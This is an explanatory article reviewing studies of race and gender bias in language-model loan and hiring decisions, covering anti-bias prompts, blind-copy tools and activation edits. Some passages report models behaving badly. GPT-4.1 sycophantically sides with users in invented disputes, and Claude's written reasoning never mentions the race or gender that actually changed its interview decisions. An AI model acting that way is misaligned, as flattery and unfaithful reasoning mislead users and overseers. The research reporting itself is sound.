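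Yang and colleagues then reran Tamkin's 70 cases on two versions of Meta's Llama 3.1. They compared 14 changes of race, sex or age with paraphrases that altered about as much of the text, and none of the changes moved the answers significantly more than a paraphrase did. These included describing a person as Black instead of white in the larger version, which raised the log-odds of a favourable answer by 1.00 on average and would look like a strong preference without the comparison.

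These results don't show that Llama is unbiased. The tests measured how much the answers moved, not the direction. Paraphrases may raise some answers and lower others, whereas a change of race or sex that mostly raises them gives one group an advantage. In a separate experiment on guessing occupations from biographies, Yang and colleagues did track direction and found a clear gender bias.

The result is a bigger problem for the distance from the blind baseline, which also ignores direction. Christian and Mazor's blind files replace "he" or "she" with "they" and remove the words for race and sex, so some of the distance could come from the change in wording alone. The instruction adds more words, which could change an answer whether or not the file mentions race.

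One way to find out would be to tell a model to ignore a person's race or sex when it has been given neither. *Invisibilization as a Source of Probability Bias in Language Models* comes close to this test. The paper asked models how far they would trust another participant's report about the colour of a chip. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, on its low-effort setting, declined to make an assessment in 34 percent of sessions when the participant was Black and 13 percent when the participant was white. When told to treat the description as irrelevant and assess the participant like any other, it declined in 63 to 93 percent of sessions for every group, including participants for whom it had no description.

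Since those participants had no race or sex in the prompt, the instruction alone must have changed the model's behaviour towards them. Something similar may explain part of the drift in GPT-4.1 and Qwen. It makes little difference to an applicant whether race or the instruction about race changed an answer, but it matters a good deal to a developer, because making the model less sensitive to race would not stop the instruction from distorting its answers.

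### Whether newer models can set information aside

Models stronger than GPT-4.1 and Qwen2.5-7B might be better at reproducing the decisions they would make if they hadn't been told a person's race or sex. The evidence from studies of other tasks is mixed.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, asked nine models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, to forecast events that had already happened, with the instruction to use only knowledge from before January 2023. Some of the events took place before the models finished training, so the models had probably read about the outcomes. Others happened too late for any of the models to know about them. If the models could set aside what they knew, they should have forecast both kinds equally well. The instruction removed 48 percent of the difference in accuracy. The remaining gap was larger in models trained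 to reason at length.

Prior knowledge is a likelier explanation for the weaker forecasts of later events than those events being harder to predict. Li and colleagues compared two models on questions about the end of 2024, which fell inside the training period of DeepSeek-V3.2 but after that of GPT-5.1. They scored forecasts from 0 to 1, where lower is better and a constant guess of 50 percent scores 0.25. DeepSeek scored 0.136 and GPT-5.1 scored 0.204, even though GPT-5.1 did slightly better on events that neither model could have known about.

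Knowledge from training is spread through the model and may be harder to set aside than one word in a prompt. *The Curse of Knowledge in Role-Playing Language Models* (Zhang, 2026) tested whether models can set aside information in the prompt. In one scene, two mechanics say in Spanish that a mirror is hidden in a warehouse. The model plays a bystander who doesn't understand Spanish, and a companion asks what the mechanics said. To allow for lucky guesses, Zhang paired each scene with a twin in which a different object was hidden somewhere else, and subtracted the rate at which replies mentioned the twin's secret.

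The 11 open-weight models, which anyone can download, revealed the content of speech their characters could not understand 67 percentage points more often than guessing would explain. When the characters could not hear the speech, the figure was 72 points. Five of six proprietary models leaked much less often, with GPT-6 Sol at most one point above guessing and Claude Opus 5.5 at most 5.4 points above. When the prompt listed the languages its character knew, Claude Sonnet 5.5 leaked in 26 percent of cases after adjusting for guesses, but in only 3 percent when it reasoned for longer.

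Good performance could still depend on trivial details. With a different layout, character description and question, Gemini 3.1 Pro's leak rate rose from zero to 21 percent. The leading models can clearly hold back information better than the older results suggest, but not reliably in every format.

Keeping a secret is also easier than undoing a bias. The model playing the bystander only has to avoid mentioning the mirror, but a model assessing the baker has to give an answer about the loan, and it can avoid the word "Black" without knowing what it would have answered if it hadn't been told the baker's race. Zhang found that hidden facts affected choices as well as words. When four open-weight models chose where their character should search, a fact the character couldn't know made them 49 to 63 percentage points more likely to choose the place it pointed to.

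Warnings sometimes work. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) reports that seeing earlier grades lowered the scores given by seven of eight models that were grading other models' work. In one test of 441 samples, a warning reduced the earlier grades' estimated effect on GPT-4.1's accuracy to zero, though the margin of error was about five percentage points either way. The paper still recommends leaving out the earlier grades where possible.

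### Asking a fresh copy

A language model that has read the baker's file can consult a copy of itself that hasn't, which a person can't do. Christian and Mazor gave GPT-4.1 and Qwen a tool that sends a prompt to a new copy of the same model and returns its answer. The copy can't see the earlier conversation. The model could write "The applicant is 41 and owns a bakery", leave out "Black", and request a decision on the loan. If it removes every clue to race and sex, the copy's answer is blind to both, and the model doesn't have to estimate what it would have decided without that information.

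According to its description, the tool could test how a model would respond without previous context, but the researchers did not tell the models when to use it. How often the models used it depended heavily on the instruction.

| Instruction | Qwen2.5-7B used the tool | GPT-4.1 used the tool |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 3% |
| Do not discriminate | 1% | 0% |
| Ignore race and gender | 30% | 24% |
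| Simulated ignorance | 8% | 35% |

The models almost never used the tool when told not to discriminate, perhaps because that instruction doesn't mention doing without information. An organisation worried about the law might find that instruction the most natural one to write.

When the models did consult a copy, they often redacted the file badly. GPT-4.1 never explicitly stated the person's race or gender under the two instructions that prompted most of its calls, but it left in gendered pronouns in 33 percent of calls when told to ignore the information and in 18 percent under simulated ignorance. Qwen left them in 78 and 65 percent of its calls, respectively, and sometimes stated race or gender explicitly. Some calls also left out the user's question.

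If we combine the first two steps, GPT-4.1 consulted a copy without gendered pronouns in only about 16 percent of cases when told to ignore race and gender, and in about 29 percent under simulated ignorance. Most of the time, then, the model did not get a properly blind answer on its own initiative.

The researchers therefore tested the last step separately. They gave each model a conversation in which it had already sent a correctly redacted file to a copy and received a "yes" or "no". Both models usually followed this blind answer, even though they couldn't reliably imagine one themselves. With each of the three instructions, the average distance from the blind baseline was smaller than with no instruction, and neither model significantly favoured any group.

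This success depended on the researchers doing the redaction. A bank that can redact files correctly could skip the first model and use the copy's answer directly, which would be cheaper and quicker. The tool is more useful when nobody planned for redaction, as when a user pastes in an application and asks for advice. In those cases, the model would need to consult a copy more often and remove more of the clues, including proxies such as the baker's business association. Christian and Mazor suggest that further training or a better description of the tool could help.

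Consulting a copy also leaves a record, so an auditor can read the redacted prompt and the blind answer and check whether the model followed that answer. Christian and Mazor used blind copies to study sycophancy, the tendency to side with the user. They wrote 60 disputes, such as one between roommates about washing up, and told the model which side was the user's. The blind copy received both sides without that information.

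GPT-4.1 followed the blind answer 83 percent of the time when it favoured the user and 76 percent when it didn't. Christian and Mazor take such differences as evidence that the models were sometimes knowingly sycophantic. That may be too strong, since a model could weigh the copy's answer as one more opinion against an existing preference, without intending to flatter anyone. But the record does show a preference that couldn't be seen from the final answers alone.

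GPT-4.1 also clearly overcorrected in the disputes. With no instruction, it favoured whichever side the user was on by an average of 9.34 log-odds. When told not to be sycophantic, it favoured the other side by 5.94. Judging how much to correct is evidently difficult for biases other than those of race and sex.

### Is the blind answer worth copying?

Christian and Mazor's experiments support a fairly narrow conclusion, because they tested two models on short invented cases and required one-word answers without reasoning first. Longer and more realistic job applications create further problems for anti-bias instructions. Christian and Mazor also treat the blind answer as the fair one, so they count any departure from it as an error.

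That assumption is reasonable for the baker's loan, but not for every decision. One of Tamkin's 70 cases is about whether to order a medical test. The patient's sex affects how useful some tests are, so a doctor who didn't know it would make worse decisions. A model that departs from its blind answer in such a case may be correcting a mistake. Christian and Mazor accept that knowing some facts can make decisions fairer.

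The same question arises if developers try to train the behaviour into a model. Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*, describe earlier methods that train a model to give the answer it would have given to a "clean" prompt, without the biasing detail. This could spare the model from estimating its blind answer each time. But these methods assume, as the paper points out, that a clean prompt exists and that the model answers it well. If the model is too harsh on small bakeries when it doesn't know who owns them, training will teach it to be equally harsh when it does know.

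Demir and colleagues use a method that doesn't need a blind answer. They assembled about 2,500 pairs of prompts that differ only in race or gender. A separate model scores the quality of the answers, and training pushes the average scores for the two versions closer together. The scoring model might react to the person's gender, so in one variant of the method the researchers change the gendered words in answers about a man to make them about a woman, then score both sets of answers on the same prompt.

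This method targets the gap between groups. A model could satisfy it by giving both versions of the baker equally good answers, even if those answers were quite different from the one it would give to a redacted file. Demir and colleagues also trained for equal treatment only on pairs where race or gender should not affect a correct response. They labelled the pairs first, using rules they had developed with experts in the relevant fields.

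## Do anti-bias instructions hold up on real job applications?

The cases that Tamkin and colleagues wrote for Claude 2 were short, and a well-worded instruction removed most of the gaps between groups. An employer's prompt usually contains much more, such as a whole résumé, a company description and some indication of how selective to be. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) added these kinds of details and found gaps in interview rates of up to 12 percentage points, favouring Black and female candidates, although every prompt included an instruction against bias.

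### Adding the company's own words

Karvonen and Marks took 120 real résumés from information technology workers and dropped nine that were very long. They gave each remaining résumé Black and white names, male and female, and asked a model whether to interview the candidate.

Each prompt contained one of four instructions. The first was a short reminder that discrimination by gender, race or pregnancy is illegal. The second was Tamkin and colleagues' legal warning against discrimination in either direction. The third told the model to check whether a requirement the candidate didn't meet was necessary, or an arbitrary filter that might disproportionately exclude protected groups. In effect, this asked it to watch for disparate impact. The fourth was a three-paragraph statement about judging everyone on skills and experience, which cautioned that a language model might consistently favour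 one group even with good intentions.

When the models were given only a résumé and an anti-bias instruction, none of the seven had a gap of more than two percentage points between the interview rates for Black and white candidates, averaged over the four instructions. The researchers then added a sentence saying that Meta was hiring for mid-level technology jobs, followed by text from Meta's careers page about moving fast and taking thoughtful risks. This table shows how many percentage points higher the interview rate then was for Black candidates than for white candidates.

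| Model | Legal reminder | Warning against both directions | Check hidden assumptions | Long statement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1.3 | 7.1 | 9.6 | 8.3 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 11.3 | 7.1 | 7.5 | 9.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.2 | 10.8 | 5.4 | 11.3 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 14.4 | 4.1 | 14.9 | 13.0 |
| Gemma-3 12B | 12.6 | 9.9 | 7.2 | 11.5 |
| Gemma-3 27B | 4.5 | 4.1 | 4.1 | 2.8 |
| Gemma-2 27B | 3.5 | 1.8 | 0.4 | 2.8 |

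One percentage point is about two decisions here, so the small gaps in the last two rows could easily be due to chance. But all 28 gaps point the same way. Women also did better than men in 25 of the 28 combinations, though usually by a smaller margin. No instruction worked best for every model. The warning against both directions gave Mistral its smallest gap by far but gave Gemini nearly its largest.

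The models accepted fewer candidates when the prompt included the text about Meta, which left more room for a gap. That could explain part of the change, but not all of it. With the legal reminder alone, Claude 4 Sonnet accepted 79 percent of both Black and white candidates. With the Meta text, it accepted 64 percent of Black candidates and 53 percent of white ones. A preference of the same strength in log-odds would have produced, under the legal reminder alone, rates of roughly 86 percent for Black candidates and 79 percent for white ones.

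Karvonen and Marks tested whether Meta's language about diversity caused the gaps. They deleted the final part of the text, which included the statement that Meta needs "as many different voices as we can get", and reran GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini. Gaps of a similar size remained. Most of the language about diversity was gone, but the shortened text still contained phrases like "Serve everyone", so the test doesn't completely rule out this explanation. The same pattern appeared with text from General Motors, and with text from Palantir for a job in Texas.

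The study doesn't show whether the instructions helped, because all its published results come from prompts that contained one. Without an instruction, the gap with Meta's text might have been larger or smaller. The study also has no blind baseline, so the models might have raised Black candidates' chances, lowered white candidates' chances, or both.

### Selective employers and written reasoning

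Asking the models for a sentence or two of reasoning before the answer initially seemed to solve the problem. With the Meta text, average race gaps fell to between zero and four percentage points for GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

The researchers then told the models to accept only candidates in roughly the top 10 percent of IT professionals, and the gaps for Claude and Gemini rose to between seven and eight points. They used the older Claude for this test because Claude 4 Sonnet rejected almost everyone under this rule. Gaps between men and women grew too. Gemini's was largest with the long statement, which cautioned against favouring a group with good intentions. With that statement, Gemini accepted 50 percent of the women and 36 percent of the men.

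When a model accepts few people, a modest gap in percentage points can mean a large difference in chances. Under the top-10-percent rule and the instruction about hidden assumptions, GPT-4o accepted 12.6 percent of Black candidates and 6.3 percent of white candidates. White candidates were therefore accepted at 0.50 times the rate of Black candidates, far below the four-fifths rule's threshold of 0.80.

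Karvonen and Marks searched the reasoning for keywords and had GPT-4o review it, and found no justification that mentioned race or gender. They also tested Claude 4 Sonnet, which has a mode trained for longer reasoning, under a less strict selection rule. It chose Black candidates and female candidates for interviews 10 to 11 percentage points more often. For 63 résumés, its decision changed with the candidate's race or gender, but its reasoning never mentioned either in those cases.

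One of these résumés described about 20 years of IT work in the military. Claude recommended an interview "despite some format issues" when the applicant was named Tamika Williams, but recommended against one when the name was Todd Baker, citing the outdated format among its reasons.

### Howard or Georgetown

Deleting the names might not have removed the gap. In another test, Karvonen and Marks anonymised the résumés and added one line saying the candidate was an active member of a college's alumni technology network. The college was either historically Black (Howard or Morehouse) or mostly white (Georgetown or Emory). Howard and Georgetown are both in Washington, and Morehouse and Emory are both in Atlanta.

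With the Meta text and the four instructions, Mistral and Gemma-3 12B each favoured the candidates from Howard and Morehouse by an average of 7.6 percentage points, and the two larger Gemma models favoured them by two to three points. The instructions told the models not to discriminate by race, but no prompt mentioned anyone's race, so a model would have had to recognise the college as a proxy for race to comply.

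Karvonen and Marks acknowledge that colleges differ in more than their students' race. Morehouse, for instance, admits only men. Their best evidence that race was involved is that the gap mostly disappeared when they later edited the models' internal representation of race.

In *Small Changes, Big Impact*, Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models on résumés without names. They added languages, hobbies and volunteering that suggested one of four ethnic groups in Singapore. The models tended to rank Chinese and Caucasian men highest, and Malay and Indian candidates lowest. Asking for a short explanation first made the gaps slightly larger on average, though the effect varied by model.

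### Fair because it rejects everyone

Instructions can fail much more crudely in small models. In *On the Effectiveness and Generalization of Race Representations for Debiasing High-Stakes Decisions*, Nguyen and Tan (2025) tested Google's Gemma 2B and Meta's LLaMA 3.2 3B. These models have roughly a tenth as many parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) as the larger open models in Karvonen and Marks's study.

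Nguyen and Tan invented applicants to universities and jobs. Each university applicant had a grade average, a number of student clubs and strong recommendation letters, and a first name that suggested a race. Gemma admitted 62 percent of applicants with white names and 50 percent of those with Black names. LLaMA's largest gap was in hiring, where it accepted 83 percent of Asian applicants and 50 percent of white ones.

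They measured bias by comparing a model's decisions on the same qualifications under Asian, Black, Latino and white names. They counted a "yes" as 1 and a "no" as 0, took the standard deviation of the four decisions, averaged this over all profiles and multiplied by 100. A model that accepts two of the groups and rejects the other two every time scores 50, and one that always treats all four alike scores 0. The table shows the results in the university task when they added a sentence about fairness.

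| Added sentence | Gemma: bias score | Gemma: accepted | LLaMA: bias score | LLaMA: accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.5 | 55% | 14.2 | 52% |
| Do not discriminate | 19.6 | 30% | 0.9 | 99% |
| Do not discriminate, it is illegal and unethical | 23.1 | 42% | 0.1 | 100% |
| We do not support affirmative action | 0.0 | 0% | 16.5 | 80% |
| It is very important that race does not influence this | 5.5 | 4% | 0.0 | 100% |

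Gemma and LLaMA both got a perfect score for having no gap between groups, Gemma by rejecting every applicant and LLaMA by accepting every applicant. In the hiring task, four of the six instructions the researchers tried made Gemma reject everyone. An auditor who measured only the gap between groups would have approved both models, though neither was useful for choosing applicants.

These results are weak evidence about larger models. Nguyen and Tan wanted to study how bias works, so they picked prompts on which the models showed it. The models also followed other instructions poorly. The prompt for Gemma described a university that admits 1 percent of applicants, and Gemma admitted more than half. But the experiment clearly shows why studies need to report the acceptance rate alongside the gap. Karvonen and Marks do report it, and it matters for their own remedy.

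### Telling a model to ignore a name, or removing it

In the Japanese study by Hoffstedde and colleagues, removing the name worked much better than telling the model to ignore it, even though the instruction was about as explicit as it could be. The model was told, in Japanese, to disregard the name and gender completely, not to infer gender from the name, and to judge only the skills, experience and achievements in the work history.

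Candidates with women's names scored 0.162 points higher on the ten-point scale without the anti-bias instruction and 0.137 points higher with it. Using a statistical model, the researchers estimated that the instruction reduced the gap by 0.023 points, with a margin of error from a reduction of 0.068 to an increase of 0.021. So the instruction might have removed up to about two fifths of the gap, or none of it.

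The averages combine models that behaved differently. The advantage for women shrank somewhat in GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3, but it grew in Llama 3.3, which had shown no clear preference beforehand. All five models clearly favoured women when told to ignore gender.

Hoffstedde and colleagues tested only one wording, and another might work better. Their prompts were also much plainer than the ones about Meta, with a fictional company, a job title and up to 2,000 characters of work history. An instruction can therefore fail even without culture text or a strict selection rule. The answer format may be part of the reason. A slight preference for one name can show up in a score from 1 to 10, but it changes a yes-or-no answer only when the candidate is near the cutoff.

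### Different models, prompts and tasks

None of the three studies found an instruction that worked reliably, and their results differ on which groups the models favour. Karvonen and Marks found an advantage for women and for Black candidates. Hoffstedde and colleagues also found an advantage for women, but in Nguyen and Tan's study, Gemma favoured white and Asian applicants.

Some of this depends on the model. Gemma 2B and LLaMA 3.2 ranked the racial groups differently on similar tasks, and the fairness sentences made one more likely to reject people and the other more likely to accept them.

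The wording of a job advertisement can also affect how models score candidates. In *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs*, Kitahara and Yamaguchi (2026) varied this wording for candidates with identical qualifications and tested six small models. Words like "competitive" and "decisive" lowered the scores of female candidates, and phrases such as "seamless cultural fit" lowered those of non-white candidates. They didn't test an anti-bias instruction, but their results suggest that the direction of the gap depends on what the company text says, and that some text could favor white and male candidates rather than Black and female ones.

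Most of the models in these studies are now old. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) tested several newer ones, each on 24,024 pairs of candidates with distinctively Black and white names. OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini, from March 2026, showed no significant difference by race or gender. Google's Gemma 4, Alibaba's Qwen3.5 and Zhipu's GLM-5.1 favoured Black candidates by 0.7, 1.0 and 1.6 percentage points respectively.

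Those prompts had no anti-bias instruction and no text about company culture, so they resemble the simple test that all of Karvonen and Marks's models passed. An employer can't infer from GPT-5.4-mini's good result how the model would respond to several paragraphs about Meta. Hoffstedde and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.6, a 2026 model, an anti-bias instruction and it still favoured women, but their prompts also had no culture text. It is still unknown whether current models would pass the full test.

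### Moving race to the midpoint

Karvonen and Marks's remedy changes the model's calculations instead of its instructions. As a model processes text, each of its layers produces long lists of numbers called activations. Researchers have found that a concept such as race often corresponds to a direction in these numbers, and that moving the activations along this direction changes how strongly the model associates the text with one group.

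Karvonen and Marks began by finding the direction. They ran the models on Tamkin and colleagues' invented cases, averaged the activations at each layer separately for Black and white people, and subtracted one average from the other. They divided each number in the result by its usual variation, so that a few very large numbers would not dominate, and scaled the direction to a length of one. They did the same for men and women.

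Next, they found the midpoint between the two groups along that direction:

$$b_d = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\langle r_{d,+}, u_d\rangle + \langle r_{d,-}, u_d\rangle\right)$$

Here d is either race or gender, u is the direction, and the two r's are the groups' average activations. The angle brackets measure how far along the direction an activation lies. Finally, whenever the model reads a new résumé, the edit moves every activation v to the midpoint:

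$$v' = v - \sum_{d}\left(\langle v, u_d\rangle - b_d\right)u_d$$

Suppose an activation had only two numbers and the first one represented race. If the first number averages 8 for Black applicants and 2 for white ones, the midpoint is 5. The edit sets the first number to 5, so the activations of a Black applicant at (7, 3) and a white applicant at (1, 3) both become (5, 3), and the rest of the calculation is the same for both. Real activations have thousands of numbers, and the edit applies at every layer and every word.

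Karvonen and Marks first tried removing the direction, which sets the value along it to 0 instead of 5. This made the Gemma-3 models stop giving valid answers, perhaps because 0 was far from any value they normally produced.

The midpoint edit nearly closed the gaps in all four open models. The table averages interview rates over the four instructions, with the Meta text in the prompt. The last column shows the change in score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects.

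| Model | Before: white / Black | After: white / Black | Change in exam score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 33.9% / 45.5% | 33.2% / 32.7% | −0.10 |
| Gemma-2 27B | 78.5% / 80.7% | 79.5% / 79.1% | −0.48 |
| Gemma-3 27B | 81.2% / 85.1% | 86.5% / 86.9% | −1.11 |
| Gemma-3 12B | 48.3% / 58.6% | 66.9% / 67.1% | −3.71 |

Averaged over the instructions, the remaining gap was typically under one percentage point and never above 2.5 in any test. The edit also worked in the test with Howard and Georgetown, even though the direction it used came from text about race, not colleges. This is good evidence that the models had inferred race from the college. The edit slightly overcorrected in Gemma-3 12B, which then favoured the candidates from Georgetown and Emory by about two points.

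The edit also had a less welcome effect on acceptance rates. Mistral's edited rates are close to its old rate for white candidates, while Gemma-3 12B's are higher than its old rates for either group. Karvonen and Marks attribute such changes mainly to the correction of bias, but correcting Gemma's gap between 48 and 59 percent doesn't require accepting 67 percent of everyone. The groups became equal while the decisions shifted, as happened with the instructions in Christian and Mazor's experiments. Without the Meta text, the edit changed acceptance rates by no more than 1.8 points, so the size of the shift depends on the prompt.

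Another choice is how strong to make the edit. *A Framework for Task-Agnostic Counterfactual Fairness in Transformers through Activation Steering* (2026) describes an edit that adds a chosen multiple of the difference between two activations. The paper measures both bias and accuracy at a range of multiples, because stronger edits can make the model worse at its task.

An employer also needs access to the model's internal calculations to make this edit. Karvonen and Marks could edit Mistral and Gemma, which anyone can download, but not GPT-4o, Claude or Gemini. The companies that run those models would have to offer the edit.

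### When editing fails

Nguyen and Tan had less success with a similar idea. They swapped pieces of activations between applicants to find the part that represents race. If replacing a piece of Scott's activation with the corresponding piece of Deandre's has the same effect on the decision as changing the name, that piece probably represents race. In Gemma, the best piece reproduced the effect of a name change 85 percent of the time in the university task.

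Replacing this piece with its average over all applicants lowered Gemma's bias score from 13.5 to 5.8 in admissions and from 8.6 to 5.3 in hiring, and raised its acceptance rates by five points or less. Deleting the piece worked better in admissions, but in hiring it made Gemma reject every applicant.

Averaging, an edit designed to give all groups the same representation of race, made LLaMA's hiring decisions more biased by severely overcorrecting. The acceptance rate for white applicants rose from 50 to 85 percent, while the rate for Asian applicants fell from 83 to 20 percent.

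Nguyen and Tan's edit also transferred poorly to a new prompt format. The piece they found in Gemma's admissions decisions reduced bias in hiring too, but when they presented university applicants as a bulleted list instead of a sentence, the edit cut the overall acceptance rate from 41 to 4 percent. Karvonen and Marks's direction, however, carried over from short invented cases to long résumés. They used larger models and edited one direction per attribute at every layer, whereas Nguyen and Tan edited hundreds of dimensions at one layer. Any of these differences could explain the better result.

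### Is the edited model blind to race?

Building the edit requires using race. Karvonen and Marks needed text they knew was about Black or white people, much as the company in the promotion example needed data on sex. Once built, the edit applies the same formula to every applicant, and nobody has to look up or guess an applicant's race.

However, the formula does not move everyone by the same amount. In the two-number example, it moves the Black applicant down by two and the white applicant up by four. This is better described as erasing information about race than as adjusting each person according to race, because both applicants end up in the same place and the model no longer has the race value it would need to favour either. An instructed model that compensates for race still has that value, and can compensate too much.

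The erasure may be incomplete, because a model can represent race in ways that a single direction misses. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) tested edits meant to switch gender in Llama-2 7B. After one edit that matched the groups' averages, a newly trained classifier could identify the original gender 94 percent of the time, up from 78 percent before. Switching gender is a different goal from moving it to a midpoint, but the result shows that an edit can change a model's output while leaving plenty of information about the original attribute.

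Information that doesn't seem to affect a model's decisions can still do so under other conditions. In *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, Bank of England researchers Tripathy and Buckmann (2026) gave Gemma-3 12B 1,500 pairs of mortgage applications. Changing the applicant's name from a typically white one to a typically Black one made no difference to approvals, but the difference between the model's internal representations of the two groups grew through almost all the layers. When the researchers magnified this difference and added it back in the middle layers, they could reverse nearly all of the decisions they targeted. Such a large artificial change doesn't happen in ordinary use, but they also had another language model rewrite the prompt repeatedly, which produced significant bias against Black applicants without openly asking for it.

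This same Gemma model favoured Black candidates by ten percentage points when given information about Meta. It treated mortgage applicants evenly while still representing race, which may help explain how changing the prompt could bring out a preference that a simpler test had missed.

Even if the edit erased race perfectly, the model might not make the same decisions it would make without seeing race. The researchers chose the midpoint between Black and white, and a model reading a résumé with no name might produce a different value. An employer could check by comparing the edited model's decisions with the original model's decisions on redacted résumés. If the original Gemma-3 12B accepted 53 percent of candidates with redacted résumés and the edited model accepted 67 percent of candidates, the edit would have made the groups equal by lowering the employer's standards.

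## Whom do models favour once they have been taught to avoid bias?

Karvonen and Marks's study can't show how much of the advantage for Black and female candidates came from the anti-bias instruction and how much from the models' training. An earlier Anthropic experiment, reported in *The Capacity for Moral Self-Correction in Large Language Models* (Ganguli, Askell and colleagues, 2023), varied the instruction and the training separately. The researchers asked the company's models to advise an imaginary law professor on which students to admit to a class.

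The professor had few places and asked for a yes-or-no answer about each student, given the student's race, sex, admission test score and undergraduate grades. The scores and grades came from a survey of American law students in the 1990s. The researchers described each student once as Black and once as white, and measured the average difference in the probability of a "yes".

One version of the prompt contained only the question. Another also asked for a fair recommendation "in no way based on the race or gender of the student". A third included the same instruction and had the model write about how to avoid discrimination before it answered.

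The researchers also tested each model at several points during its training on human ratings (reinforcement learning from human feedback). The table shows the results for their largest model, with 175 billion parameters. The numbers are percentage points, and positive ones mean that Black students had the better chance.

| Training steps | Question alone | With instruction | With instruction and reasoning |
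|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | about −15 | −15 | about −5 |
| 200 | White students favoured | White students favoured | 0 |
| 600 | White students favoured | 0 | Black students favoured |
| 800 | −3 | Black students favoured | +7 |
| 1,000 | White students favoured | +10 | Black students favoured |

Further training shrank the gap, but it closed and then reversed the gap only when the model was also given the instruction. A professor who told the most heavily trained version to leave race out of its advice would have received advice that favoured Black students by ten points. The instruction alone did not produce this reversal.

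The results also depended on model size. After 800 steps, models with fewer than 52 billion parameters treated Black and white students about equally, with or without the instruction. The 52-billion-parameter model favoured white students by about 15 points when given only the question, and Black students by about 5 points when given the instruction as well. With the question alone, its gap was much larger than that of the model three times its size. The team trained each size only once and didn't systematically test other wordings, so the exact figures may be partly due to chance.

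The team's test of stereotypes did not produce a similar reversal. In one question, a grandfather and grandson are trying to book an Uber, and the model has to say which of them was uncomfortable using the phone. In the largest model, an instruction to avoid stereotypes cut the bias score by about 43 percent, and adding written reasoning cut it by 84 percent. The Uber question offers "can't be determined" as an answer, so the model only has to choose it. The professor's question has no neutral answer, so to treat two students alike, the model has to give them the same probability of a "yes" without seeing their files side by side.

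### Preferences without an instruction

Most newer models in hiring audits favour women, and many favour Black candidates, without any instruction about bias. Gao and colleagues gave each model a real job posting and one candidate's profile, and asked whether to arrange a phone interview. GPT-3.5-turbo, the only 2023 model among the 14 they tested, favoured white names by 2.12 percentage points. Nine of the 13 later models significantly favoured Black names, by up to 3.01 points, and none significantly favoured white names.

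The pattern for gender was similar. GPT-3.5-turbo favoured men by 1.92 points, while 10 of the 12 later models tested on gender favoured women. Claude 3 Haiku had the largest gap, at 5.80 points. Because it accepted only about a quarter of candidates, this gap meant that men passed at roughly 0.79 times the rate of women, just below the four-fifths threshold. Most of the other gaps were under two points. For comparison, Gao and colleagues cite a field experiment in which human recruiters at 108 large American companies favoured white names by 1.6 points.

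Gao and colleagues report a reversal between generations of models. But only one model represents the older generation, and other audits of that model have produced conflicting results. *Asking an AI for salary negotiation advice is a matter of concern* cites two studies of the same version of GPT-3.5, one of which found extensive racial and gender bias while the other found neither. The agreement among the newer models is therefore stronger evidence than their contrast with the older one.

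A model with a racial gap near zero can still change its decisions when the candidate's name changes. GPT-5.4-mini showed no significant racial preference, but it gave the two candidates different answers in 7.4 percent of pairs. The white candidate won 871 of these and the Black candidate won 904. Gemma 4 did favour Black names, but its answers differed in only 2.3 percent of pairs, about a third as often.

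The Wharton audit described earlier used richer files. Its first version, *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (Gaebler, Goel and colleagues, 2024), used 801 real applications for teaching jobs in a Texas school district, each with a résumé and a transcript of a video interview. The researchers made eight copies of each application, one for each combination of two sexes and four races, and asked eight models to rate the applicants from 1 to 5. The models generally rated women moderately higher than men, and Black, Hispanic and Asian applicants moderately higher than white ones. The racial gaps were smaller in the two models from the French company Mistral.

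The Texas district is racially diverse, so a model might have inferred that its pupils would benefit from a diverse staff. Gaebler and colleagues tested this with GPT-3.5 by replacing the district's name with that of a mostly white district in West Virginia, and the pattern remained.

Race and sex can also interact. An, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Gender and Racial Biases in Large Language Models*, had GPT-3.5 score about 361,000 invented résumés for entry-level jobs on a scale from 0 to 100. They assigned the names, work history, education and skills at random. This table compares each group with white men of similar experience and education. The last column shows the difference in the chance of being hired if an employer took everyone who scored at least 80, about 35 percent of candidates.

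| Candidate | Difference in score | Difference in chance of being hired |
|---|---|---|
| Black woman | +0.38 | +1.7 points |
| White woman | +0.22 | +1.4 points |
| Black man | −0.30 | −1.4 points |

In An and colleagues' study, the scores of Black and white candidates differed by only 0.07 points out of 100, because the advantage for Black women almost cancelled out the penalty for Black men. Comparing candidates by race alone might have led the researchers to conclude that race hardly mattered. They later tested five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and reported in VoxDev that all five favoured women and most penalised Black men (*AI hiring tools exhibit complex gender and racial biases*, 2025).

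### When the advert welcomes everyone

An employer's own text can push a model towards one group without mentioning bias. Kitahara and Yamaguchi showed that phrases about "cultural fit" lowered the scores of non-white candidates. They also wrote adverts with inclusive language, such as a promise of equal opportunity and a welcome for people from underrepresented backgrounds, and asked six small models to rate from 1 to 10 how strongly they would recommend each job to a candidate.

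| Candidate's race | Inclusive advert | "Cultural fit" advert |
|---|---|---|
| White | 7.16 | 6.16 |
| Black | 8.45 | 6.25 |
| Hispanic | 8.38 | 6.41 |
| Asian | 8.26 | 6.69 |

White candidates had the lowest average with both kinds of advert, but the inclusive wording made the gap much larger. Kitahara and Yamaguchi call this "prosocial overcorrection".

Part of the result has a more innocent explanation. The models were recommending jobs to candidates, as a job board does, not choosing candidates for an employer. A careers adviser might reasonably recommend a job more warmly to a Black jobseeker if the advert explicitly welcomes underrepresented applicants. The profiles also stated the candidate's race but gave no work history or qualifications, so the models had little else to base a recommendation on. The result shows that an advert's wording can change how much race affects recommendations,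 but it is weaker evidence of how a model would choose between two full résumés.

### What an instruction adds

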